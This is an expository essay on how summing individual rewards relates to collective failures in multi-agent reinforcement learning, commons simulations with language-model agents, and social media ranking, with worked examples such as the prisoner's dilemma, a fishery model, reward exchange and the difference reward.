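# Collective failures from summed individual rewards in multi-agent learning and recommender systems

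## What it means to add up rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score. Many systems involve several such scores, such as one for each robot in a team or one for each user of a social media app. Designers who need a single target often add the scores. Economists and computer scientists have long used this total as a standard measure of how well a group is doing, but critics blame the practice of adding scores for depleted shared resources, feeds designed to hold attention, and hostile divisions within populations. Whether the critics are right depends on whether a given system adds scores at all and, if it does, on what it adds.

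### Agents, returns and Markov games

An agent is whatever makes decisions, such as a program that steers a car. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

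*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example. An agent is one step from the end of a corridor, where it collects a single reward of 1. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent tries again if it fails. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The expected return V satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. This is 0.024 less than the full reward because a delayed reward is discounted.

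A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, models several agents acting in a shared, changing environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. A game with a single state reduces to the payoff table in game theory textbooks, which *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) uses as its starting point.

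Write Jᵢ for the expected return of agent i. In the notation of *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), lightly adapted, Jᵢ = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the list of all the agents' actions. Because aₜ contains everybody's actions, Jᵢ depends on every agent's policy, while agent i controls only its own. The summed objective is

W = J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ.

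If all agents discount the future at the same rate, W is also the expected return of a single imaginary agent that receives r₁ + … + rₙ at every step. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to merge agents with the same discount rate into one.

### Three systems that go by one name

People use the phrase "optimising individual rewards" for three quite different arrangements.

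In own-reward training, each agent adjusts its policy only to raise its own Jᵢ. No part of the system maximises the total, W, which researchers compute afterwards to see how the group fared. A city of self-driving cars that each minimise their own passenger's commute would be one example.

In a team trained on the summed reward, by contrast, every agent learns from one signal that reflects the total. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models. A "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists share one set of model weights and coordinate through a message board. Every token they write receives the same training signal, which is derived from the total reward across all the agents. The researchers do not estimate what each agent contributed.

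A platform adds up rewards across its users. Its designers pick a quantity they can measure for each user, and a central system chooses what to show in order to make that quantity large. Feeds mainly optimise predicted clicks, shares and likes, according to *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, describes how engineers then test changes to the algorithm against figures such as daily active users. The number of daily active users is itself a sum, in which each person counts as 1 if they were active that day and 0 if not.

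The terms in the platform's sum also mean something different from those in a Markov game. In the game, the reward defines the agent's goal, so Jᵢ is the right quantity by definition. Clicks are a company's measurement of a user's behavior, and they may not reflect the user's own aims.

### A dilemma with two players

The prisoner's dilemma shows how far apart own-reward training and the sum can lie. Garrido-Merchán gives it these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

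| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent facing a cooperator gets a reward of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other agent defects, it gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. An agent that counts only its own reward therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two such agents get 1 each, a total of 2. A maximiser of the sum chooses mutual cooperation, which has the highest of the four possible totals (6, 5, 5 and 2).

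This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The cause is an externality, an effect of one agent's action on others that its own reward leaves out. If both players are cooperating and one switches to defection, that player gains 2 and lowers the other's reward by 3. A player trained only on its own reward takes only the gain into account, whereas a maximiser of the summed reward W values the switch at 2 − 3 = −1 and rejects it.

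These two ways of training are the ends of a continuum. In one experiment in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each agent's reward is its own score plus η times the sum of everyone else's. Setting η to 0 gives own-reward training, and setting it to 1 gives the summed reward. With this reward in the table above, an agent facing a cooperator would get 3 + 3η for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so cooperating is better when η exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, it would get 5η for cooperating and 1 + η for defecting, so cooperating is better when η exceeds 1/4.

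*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses the same idea to measure how severe a dilemma is. The measure is the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep, while passing the rest to others, before acting selfishly becomes the better choice again. For this table, the limit is 60 per cent. In this example, at least, adding enough of the others' rewards to each agent's own removes the incentive to act selfishly.

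### When a sum can be split up

Critics of summing often have a narrower property in mind, which is separability. Let xᵢ stand for what person i receives. An objective is separable if

W = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

so that each person's term depends only on what that person receives. Provided that one person's share does not limit another's, a designer can then maximise each term alone. Adding does not guarantee this. In general each term may depend on the whole list x₁, …, xₙ, because people's rewards depend on what others do or receive.

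*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, by Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, gives an example from road traffic in which four drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one road that always takes 45 minutes and one congestible road that takes ten minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. Two drivers take each route, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If an instant shortcut then joins the two congestible roads, every driver takes both of them, because a congestible road takes only 40 minutes even with all four cars on it. Each trip now takes 80 minutes, so the extra road has made everyone slower, a result known as Braess's paradox.

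Total commute time is a sum of individual times, but it is not separable, because each car on a congestible road adds ten minutes to the trip of every other car there. A planner minimising the total would leave the shortcut empty, and the total would be 260 minutes. It is 320 instead because each driver minimises only their own time. Kwon and colleagues are still wary of simply giving every car the city's total as its goal, since passengers want their own commute to be short.

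A feed that ranks posts for each user by that user's predicted engagement treats its objective as separable. It chooses what to show one user without considering how that user's angry reply would affect someone else. Real platforms depart from this in places. Bernstein and colleagues mention algorithms that weigh the effect of one user's feedback on other users who would otherwise get few replies. Separability is therefore a design choice, and a platform can relax it while still summing individual rewards.

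### The total as a benchmark

Much of the multi-agent literature treats W as the obvious standard. Bahmani and colleagues call it a "utilitarian benchmark for collective optimality". Garrido-Merchán's glossary equates the team reward of reinforcement learning with the utilitarian welfare of game theory, and defines the "price of anarchy" as the gap between independent learners and a central planner. In the prisoner's dilemma, independent learners get a total of 2, while a central planner gets 6.

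The benchmark is useful even where no one behaves selfishly. Bahmani and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. For a one-time cost of $1 million each, they can expand it and earn $6 million each per year from then on. Their rewards are identical, but Alice discounts the future by a factor of 2/3 a year and Bob by 1/3. Alice would expand at once, while Bob would never expand. By the paper's formula, immediate expansion yields a combined discounted payoff of 13, and no expansion yields 13.5. Waiting two years and then expanding yields about 14.1, the highest total. Neither owner would have picked that plan alone, but their manager can settle the disagreement by choosing the plan with the highest sum.

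### The charge as an argument

The critics write mostly about platforms. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the values in feed algorithms still centre on the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation, and that giving these too much weight can harm society. In Stanford HAI's summary of their commentary, *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), they say the algorithm "has no way to reason about societies". *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) contains a similar warning about rankings that serve individual experience at society's expense. According to *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, nearly every optimisation loop centres on per-user measures, while polarisation is at best audited afterwards.

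Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The system maximises a sum of individual quantities.
2. Some shared good, such as a fish stock or civil relations between political camps, appears in none of the summands (the quantities being added).
3. Raising the summands damages that good.
4. So the policy that maximises the sum damages the good.

In a fishing game, no agent earns a reward for fish left in the water, but the stock determines every future catch, so it appears indirectly in each Jᵢ. A maximiser of W that gives enough weight to future rewards therefore has reason to protect the stock. Harm to people outside the system does not appear in any Jᵢ, however long the time horizon. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that social media's objective has too short a time horizon and leaves out the welfare of non-users affected by misinformation and polarisation. A longer horizon could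 address only the first criticism.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and it has to hold at the maximum, because some ways of raising engagement may be harmless. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), Lerman argues for a mechanism but does not test it. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so algorithms learn to provoke them. Users' responses then become new training data, and across millions of people this loop feeds hostility between groups. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) assumes in its model that engagement peaks where disagreement persists. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which surveys the criticism, reports that researchers do not yet know the exact role of algorithms in polarisation. Bernstein and colleagues themselves regard it as unsettled whether maximising individual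 experience harms society. They point out that engagement-driven recommendations can help members of marginalised groups find one another but can also expose them to harassment.

### Four sources of failure

When a system does damage a shared good, the fault can lie at any of four points.

The system may not be optimising the sum. Own-reward agents in the prisoner's dilemma end at 2 because they aren't trained on the total. The apple-harvesting agents in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) over-harvested their shared supply when they learned from the game's own rewards. Summing can't be blamed for such results, because the agents' rewards were never summed in training.

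Agents may also receive the sum but be unable to learn from it. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents share every payoff. If both choose action A they get 10, if both choose B they get 6, and if both choose C they get 4. If one chooses A and the other B, they lose 20, and any other mismatch yields nothing. While its partner still picks at random, an agent expects −3.33 from A, −4.67 from B and 1.33 from C. Both therefore drift to C and get 4 instead of 10, even though neither is selfish. In large groups, it is also hard to work out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared outcome, a problem called credit assignment. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a simulation with 168 agents in which any single agent would probably learn poorly from the group-wide reward.

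A system can also maximise the right kind of total but include the wrong quantities in it. Clicks may misrepresent what users value, and a total with one term per user leaves out people who don't use the system. Some critics think a perfect record of what every person wants would still supply the wrong quantities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects even the preferences of humanity at large as a target, and instead favours standards that the affected parties negotiate for each social role.

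Finally, adding rewards may be the wrong way to combine them. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator in the table above rose from 5 to 7, the largest total would be 7, all of it going to one player. Similarly, in an apple-harvesting game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), the highest group total came from a run in which one agent took about 560 of 657 apples. The sum is only one welfare function, which *Policy Aggregation* (2024) describes as a rule that maps a list of individual utilities to a single value. Other welfare functions would score such a lopsided outcome much lower.

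Experiments can distinguish some of these causes. If agents do better when they train on W instead of their own rewards, the original problem was that nothing optimised the total. If they train on W and still fall short of what a planner could achieve, the learning has failed. When a system reaches a high total but people are worse off, a designer can add a separate term to the sum for the good that was damaged. If this removes the harm, the cause was the choice of terms. Harm that persists because a few people's gains outweigh everyone else's losses suggests that the problem is adding rewards across people.

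## Commons collapse and whether the sum causes it

Overfishing is a textbook case of a depleted commons, and a small model of a fishery can show what a maximiser of the total would do. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish and starts full. Five fishers use it for twelve months. Each month, all five say how much they want to catch, and if their combined requests exceed the stock, they split it equally. The remaining stock then doubles before the next month, up to 100 tons. These figures come from GovSim, a simulation for testing language models that Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). The model here omits GovSim's rule that the stock dies out if it falls below 5 tons.

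### The best plan and the worst equilibrium

If the fishers empty the lake in the first month, they catch 100 tons in total, or 20 each, and nothing grows back.

The most they could catch in a year is much higher. Their total catch is the 100 tons they start with, plus everything that grows back, minus whatever they leave at the end. Regrowth is greatest when they leave 50 tons, which double to 100. Leaving 60 tons adds only 40, because the lake can't hold more than 100, and leaving 40 tons also adds 40. The fish can grow back eleven times between the twelve catches, so the total can't exceed 100 + 11 × 50 = 650 tons. The fishers reach this total, which is 130 tons each, by catching 50 tons a month for eleven months and all 100 in the last.

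Fishers who care only about their own catch won't follow this plan. In month twelve, each asks for everything, because leftover fish are worth nothing to them. In month eleven, a ton left in the lake becomes at most two tons, and the fisher who left it can expect a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons. This is less than the ton they could take immediately, so everyone asks for everything in month eleven too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

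If all five fishers ask for the whole lake, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no fisher can gain by changing only its own plan. When four ask for everything, the fifth saves no fish by holding back. This is also the worst equilibrium, with a total catch of 100 tons. The lake starts with that much, and any fisher would gain by taking fish that the others left in the final month, so no equilibrium yields less.

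The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. For the lake, it is 650/100 = 6.5. For the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, it is 6/2 = 3. In both games the loss arises because the players don't maximise the total.

### When a maximiser of the total empties the lake

Maximising the total doesn't always protect the stock. Even the best twelve-month plan ends with an empty lake, because fish left after month twelve count for nothing. If the fishing lasted only one month, the best plan would take every fish at once.

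Suppose instead that the fishing never ends, but each month's catch counts only γ times as much as the previous month's. Catching 50 tons a month forever is worth 50/(1 − γ), while taking everything now is worth 100. The two are equal when γ is one half. Sustained fishing is worth 500 at γ = 0.9 but only about 83 at γ = 0.4, where maximising the total means emptying the lake in the first month. Leaving a few fish doesn't help either, because a ton left in the lake becomes at most two tons next month, and if γ is below one half, those are worth less than one ton now.

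A monthly discount factor below one half is extreme, but the threshold is that low only because these fish multiply quickly. If a stock grew by 5 per cent a year, a maximiser would empty it at any yearly discount factor below 1/1.05 (about 0.95).

Fishers who each maximise their own reward need to be more patient than a maximiser of the total to preserve the lake. Suppose each catches 10 tons a month and expects the others to do the same for as long as nobody takes more. A fisher who breaks this arrangement can empty the lake at once and take 60 tons. Keeping to it is worth 10/(1 − γ), which exceeds 60 only if γ is above 5/6. When γ is between 1/2 and 5/6, a maximiser of the total would preserve the lake, but the fishers would not keep to the arrangement. Above 5/6 they could keep to it, but emptying the lake at once is also an equilibrium, and training agents on their own rewards doesn't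 guarantee that they will learn the better one.

Maximising the total catch also gives no weight to people whose catches are left out of the total. Suppose five new fishers take over the lake after the first twelve months. If the total covers only the first group, the best plan still empties the lake in month twelve, and the newcomers get nothing. If it covers all ten fishers, the best plan leaves 50 tons in month twelve. The first group then catches 600 tons instead of 650, and the second catches 650 instead of none. Critics are right that the first plan harms outsiders, but the remedy is to add the outsiders' rewards to the sum.

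### Own-reward learners in an orchard

In 2017, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues published an early experiment with learning agents, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They put twelve agents in a simulated orchard and rewarded each one only for the apples it collected. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and an area picked bare stayed bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent learned separately through deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each possible action. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Hitting an agent with the beam didn't directly change either agent's reward.

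An agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably. Because it was alone, its own reward was also the total, and it bore all the losses from any overharvesting. With twelve agents, learning eventually made the harvest worse. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the orchard stayed healthy because the agents were still poor at finding apples. As they improved, they picked apples faster than the apples could grow back. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training, when they had moved at random. About 500 steps into an episode, no apples were left and none could grow.

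The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other with the beam rather than to show restraint, so fewer of them were picking apples at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, also attribute the recovery to the exclusion of competitors, and they test reputation as an alternative. Their agents form opinions of the behaviour they see and share them with neighbours, and an agent's reputation affects its reward. In a similar orchard, spreading these opinions increased the harvest and made the agents more peaceful.

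Excluding other agents let the commons recover, but it also made some agents much richer than others. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, which took over a territory and harvested it sustainably while the others depleted most of the remaining map. On maps with walled areas, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others did, but the average reward was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not use it.

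Perolat and colleagues calculated the group's total reward to measure efficiency, but they trained each agent only on its own reward. The collapse is therefore evidence about agents trained on individual rewards. Without a comparison group trained on the summed reward, the experiment can't show whether such agents would have preserved the orchard.

### Language models sharing a resource

Language models differ because they usually enter these games without having been trained on them. In GovSim, five copies of a model share a resource, and each copy's reward is the amount it takes. The copies discuss the situation after each month's harvest. Piatti and colleagues tried to write instructions that encouraged neither cooperation nor greed. They tested fifteen models in a fishery and in two mathematically equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river.

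Several of the weaker models ended every run with an average of 20 units per agent, which is what five fishers get by emptying the lake at once. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all twelve months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Its agents averaged 66 units each, compared with the 120 they would get by taking 10 every month. In another experiment, four agents settled into a routine for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

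Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer. The researchers think most of the models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. If so, some of these collapses came from poor reasoning as well as from a conflict of interests. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones reason much better.

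In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in an orchard game with partly hidden rules. Apples come in five colours and three stages of ripeness, and the agents must discover how many points each combination is worth and how it affects regrowth. Each agent does know from the prompt that a patch eaten bare will produce nothing for the rest of the trial and that only its own points count. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials of up to 400 steps in each of three orchards. The agents could not talk to each other, but each could carry its own notes from one trial to the next.

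Every team exhausted the orchard before the trial ended. The timing matters because even a team maximising its total would eat the last apples just before the end. The GPT and open-source models stripped the trees early in every trial, and their orchards didn't last any longer as the models gained experience. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard productive for much longer and earned an average of 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the other six.

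Knowledge of the rules doesn't explain this lead. By the last trial, Claude agents knew 76 per cent of the payoffs and GPT-6-Sol agents knew 78 per cent. But Claude agents picked 72 per cent of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-6-Sol agents. They had also inferred that it was worth waiting for apples to grow back.

Even so, the Claude teams became less restrained over time. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all the agents concluded in their notes that holding back wasn't worthwhile, because the others would strip the patches anyway. The researchers then formed a team with one agent from each of five models. The Claude agent wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others." It stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its score fell to the level of the others.

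Guo and colleagues also ran teams of GPT-6-Luna agents in which the prompt told some agents to value the group's total above their own score and the rest to care only about their own score. In the orchard, an agent always earned more by being selfish, however many of its teammates cared about the group. But agents earned more when the whole team cared about the group than when the whole team was selfish. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the results suggest that caring about the total improved the harvest. However, the researchers ran only three episodes for each mix of agents, and prompting agents to value the total is not the same as training them on a summed reward.

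### Passing on part of the reward

Another way to test whether the sum is at fault is to move agents towards it by degrees and see whether the harvest improves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe a way to do this, called reward exchange, in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i ends up with

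r′ᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

When s is 1, each agent is trained only on its own reward. When s is 1/n, each of the n agents receives an equal share of the total reward, so each does best by maximising the sum. The method requires rewards that agents can transfer and a binding commitment to transfer them.

The self-interest level is the largest s at which each agent still does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the limit of 60 per cent given earlier comes from two conditions. If the other agent cooperates, an agent that also cooperates has 3 after the exchange, because both earn 3. An agent that defects earns 5, keeps 5s and receives nothing, because the other agent has no reward to share. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if s is no more than 0.6. If the other agent defects, a cooperator earns nothing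 but receives 5(1 − s), while a defector ends up with 1, so cooperating is at least as good if s is no more than 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so the limit is 0.6.

The largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep without gaining from defection tends to fall as a group grows. Willis and colleagues give an example in which defecting adds 1 to an agent's own reward, while cooperating gives the others 3 in total, split equally among them. If each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, defecting is worth s to it and cooperating is worth 3(1 − s)/(n − 1). The two are equal when s = 3/(n + 2), so two agents can keep three quarters of their rewards, three agents can keep three fifths, and a hundred agents can keep only about 3 per cent.

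Agents can sometimes keep more of their own rewards by sharing only with those whose choices the shared rewards would affect. For example, if three agents are arranged in a ring and each one's cooperation helps only the next, each can keep three quarters of its reward and pass the other quarter to the previous agent, whose cooperation helps it.

In the five-person fishery, the share s of a catch that a fisher can keep without gaining from overfishing depends on what the others do. Once the fishers have caught half the stock, each further ton they leave becomes two. If they empty the lake together the next month, each gets 0.4 tons of this, and the exchange doesn't change that because their catches are equal. Taking the ton now is worth s, so leaving it is better if s is below 0.4. But if another fisher takes the ton in the same month, the fisher who left it gets only (1 − s)/4, which is less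 than s until s falls to one fifth. At that point the exchange is equivalent to the summed reward, and a fisher gets the same amount whoever catches the ton.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level for games where agents must learn what to do. In Commons Harvest, an orchard game for seven agents, the researchers first trained the agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and gradually adding more. Groups of two to four kept the harvest high. With five to seven, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and nothing could grow back. The researchers then lowered s in steps while training continued. They did the same in Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The table gives the average total reward from five training runs,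 for values of s close to the estimated level.

| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

They estimate that the self-interest level, s, is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. When s is 0.29, each of the seven agents values its own apple about two and a half times as much as another agent's. Under a summed reward, s would be 1/7, or about 0.14, and each agent would value all apples equally. The harvest therefore recovered as the agents' rewards moved towards the sum, well before they reached it.

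The same researchers also took agents that had learned each game alone and trained them together from the start. Agents trained on the summed reward learned to cooperate, while those trained on their own rewards did not. These results come from five runs per setting, and the researchers note that more runs or longer training might change the estimates slightly.

A high total can still leave some agents with very little. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) warns that some methods of training agents together can have this result, because the overall reward may be higher when a few agents receive low rewards. It proposes a method in which each agent learns which action it would want every agent to take. In tests on the GovSim fishery with up to 200 agents, the method preserved the stock and gave the agents equal catches.

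Agents trained on their own rewards can do badly even when their interests don't conflict. In a third game that Willis and colleagues tested, five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater a reward of 1, or green ones, which give a reward of 2 split among all five. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better by eating green ones, because it benefits later when others eat the new growth. Agents that trained as a full group from the start ate almost only red ones, because the benefit of green ones came too late for them to learn the connection. Agents learned it only when the researchers added them gradually. Reward exchange did not increase the total reward, since the agents' incentives had not been the problem.

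Learning problems also limited the harvest in Commons Harvest. Even with the summed reward, the seven agents together collected fewer apples than one trained agent did alone. All seven would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner and let that one agent harvest. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating agents that learn independently.

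## Training a team on the summed reward

The seven orchard agents trained on the summed reward did worse than one agent alone. Selfishness can't explain this result, because each agent gained whenever the group gained. An agent that receives only the group's total has to work out which of its own actions raised it, and this credit assignment problem gets harder as the team grows.

### Why a total is hard to learn from

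Suppose a team of n agents repeats a task, and the total reward in each round is the sum of the agents' separate contributions. One agent is choosing between two actions, and the better one adds δ more to the total on average. The other agents are trying different actions too, so each of their contributions varies from round to round with a standard deviation of σ. If they vary independently, their variances add, which gives the total a standard deviation of σ√(n − 1) from the teammates alone. The average effect of the agent's own choice is still δ, however many teammates it has.

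The agent can try each action m times and compare the average totals. Because of the other agents, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2(n − 1)/m). For δ to be twice as large as this noise, the agent needs

m = 8(n − 1)σ²/δ²

trials of each action. If σ equals δ, that means 8 trials in a team of two, 64 in a team of nine and 1,336 in a team of 168.

The problem can be worse in real teams. If the others' contributions rise and fall together, the noise grows in proportion to n − 1 rather than √(n − 1). The others are also learning, so their average contributions drift while the agent is collecting trials. According to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods that adjust a policy directly also make more variable updates as the number of agents grows, which can keep a large group from settling into an equilibrium.

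A single learner that chose every agent's actions would not have to divide credit among the agents, but it would have to search every combination of their actions. If 168 agents each have seven options, there are 7¹⁶⁸ combinations, or about 10¹⁴². *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* therefore recommends many small learners, each controlling one part of the system. The designer must then find a reward for each learner that it can learn from and that leads the group to a high total.

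### The difference reward

One solution is to reward each agent for the difference it makes. Let G be the group's total, aᵢ the action of agent i, and a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else. Choose a default action cᵢ for agent i, such as doing nothing. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action. If the agent switches from aᵢ to bᵢ while the others keep their actions the same, that term cancels, and Dᵢ changes by G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which is also the change in the total. An agent with a difference reward therefore has the same incentives as one with the summed reward.

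The noise is usually much lower. When the total is a sum of separate contributions, as in the model above, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. Only the agent's own effect remains, so the noise no longer depends on the size of the team.

When actions interact, the difference reward removes only some of the noise. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the total is 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. If defection is the default action, cooperating earns a difference reward of 6 − 5 = 1 when the partner cooperates and 5 − 2 = 3 when it defects, while defecting always earns 0. If the partner chooses at random, cooperating is better by 2 on average, whether the agent receives the total or the difference reward. But if the agent tries each action once, the gap between the two results has a variance of 2.5 with the total and 1 with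 the difference reward.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) introduced the difference reward in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. They named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. They called a system factored if a change in one agent's behaviour raises its own reward exactly when it raises the total. Rewarding each agent with either the shared total or the difference reward makes a system factored.

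Even when individual rewards add up to the total, an agent can often raise its own reward by lowering the total, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a system built on such rewards can quickly end up with a very low total.

In tasks that unfold over time, an agent's action also changes what happens later. To calculate the difference reward, a designer takes the record of what happened, sets everything the agent affected to a fixed value, and applies the formula for G to the altered record. The altered record doesn't have to describe a history that could occur, so the designer doesn't need to simulate the world without the agent. The designer does need a formula for G and a good idea of what each agent affects. Both are hard to get when, for example, nine agents write a report together and a grader gives it a single mark.

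### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues tested the difference reward on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle about people who want to go to a bar only when it isn't too crowded. Every week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to attend. A night with y people is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest when six people come. Six people on every night would add up to only 42, a quarter of the agents, and nobody can stay at home.

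Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night. After every visit it moves the estimate for that night towards the reward it has just received. It usually picks nights with high estimates, and its choices become less random over time. The researchers kept this learning rule the same and compared three rewards:

- an equal share of the night's value, divided among the people who attended
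- the total value of all seven nights
- the difference reward, with not attending at all as the default

In a typical run, the group's average weekly total at week 2,000 was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 with the shared total and 13.05 with the difference reward.

With equal shares, the agents spread out evenly, at about 24 a night. Each then receives e^(−4), or about 0.018. Moving to another night would make that night's crowd 25 and reduce the agent's share to about 0.016, so nobody moves. A move would still help the group, because the night the agent leaves would gain 0.058 in value and the night it joins would lose only 0.052. Agents with the difference reward can detect this small improvement, and a series of such moves gathers the surplus agents on one night. In the typical run, six agents attended on each of six nights and the other 132 attended on the seventh.

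Agents trained on the shared total had the same incentive to make these moves, but the choices of 167 other agents obscured the effect of each move. They eventually reached the best total, but this took an average of 6,500 weeks over 50 runs, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. In another version, where only one night had any value, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long. The shared total worked well with few agents but became less effective as their number grew, while the difference reward was barely affected. The results with equal shares got worse over time in both versions.

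The best total may not be a good outcome for the agents. If each agent's benefit is an equal share of its night's value, the 36 agents on the quiet nights get about 0.37 each, and the 132 on the crowded night get almost nothing. Those 132 were better off when all the agents were selfish and each got 0.018. They stay on the crowded night because training rewards each agent for its effect on the group's total. Moving to a quiet night would give one of them a share of 0.31 but lower the total by 0.03.

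The agents have learned to maximise the total, so this inequality comes from adding the benefits. The total is the same whoever gets the quiet nights, so an agent trained on it has no reason to take turns. If the agents did take turns, each would average about 0.08 a week, more than four times what each gets when all are selfish. Other welfare functions would favour taking turns.

### Companies that share a climate

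A more elaborate simulation shows a similar loss of performance in much smaller groups. InvestESG models companies and investors over 100 years of climate change. Each year, every company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and every investor decides which companies to fund. The yearly probability of a harmful event such as a drought is

P = μt/(1 + λU) + P₀,

where t is the year, U is everything that all the companies have spent on mitigation so far, and μ, λ and P₀ are constants. Any company's spending lowers the risk for all of them, but that company alone pays for it.

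Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, first found that the original version was hardly a social dilemma, since selfish agents did about as well as any others. Whether there is a dilemma depends on λ, which controls how strongly mitigation lowers the risk. If λ is very small, mitigation wastes everyone's money. If it is very large, a company profits from mitigating on its own. In between, mitigation pays off for the group but not for the company that does it. The researchers multiplied λ by 70 to put the full simulation in this middle range.

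They then trained agents on the summed reward, using two standard algorithms. In one, each agent learns separately. In the other, a central network that sees more of the system estimates how well the agents are doing. They started with one company and one investor and added one of each at a time, keeping the initial capital the same. Over ten training runs for each group size, the agents found a plan that maximised total wealth with up to two companies and two investors, but not in larger groups. The default game of five companies and three investors also ended poorly.

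A method called Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high in groups of up to ten agents, so better plans did exist. An agent's advantage is how much better an action turns out than the agent expected. Each agent learns from its own advantage plus a multiple of the other agents' advantages, and the multiple depends on how the agent's own recent actions have turned out. If they have gone better than expected, the agent favours actions that help the others, and if they have gone worse, it disfavours them.

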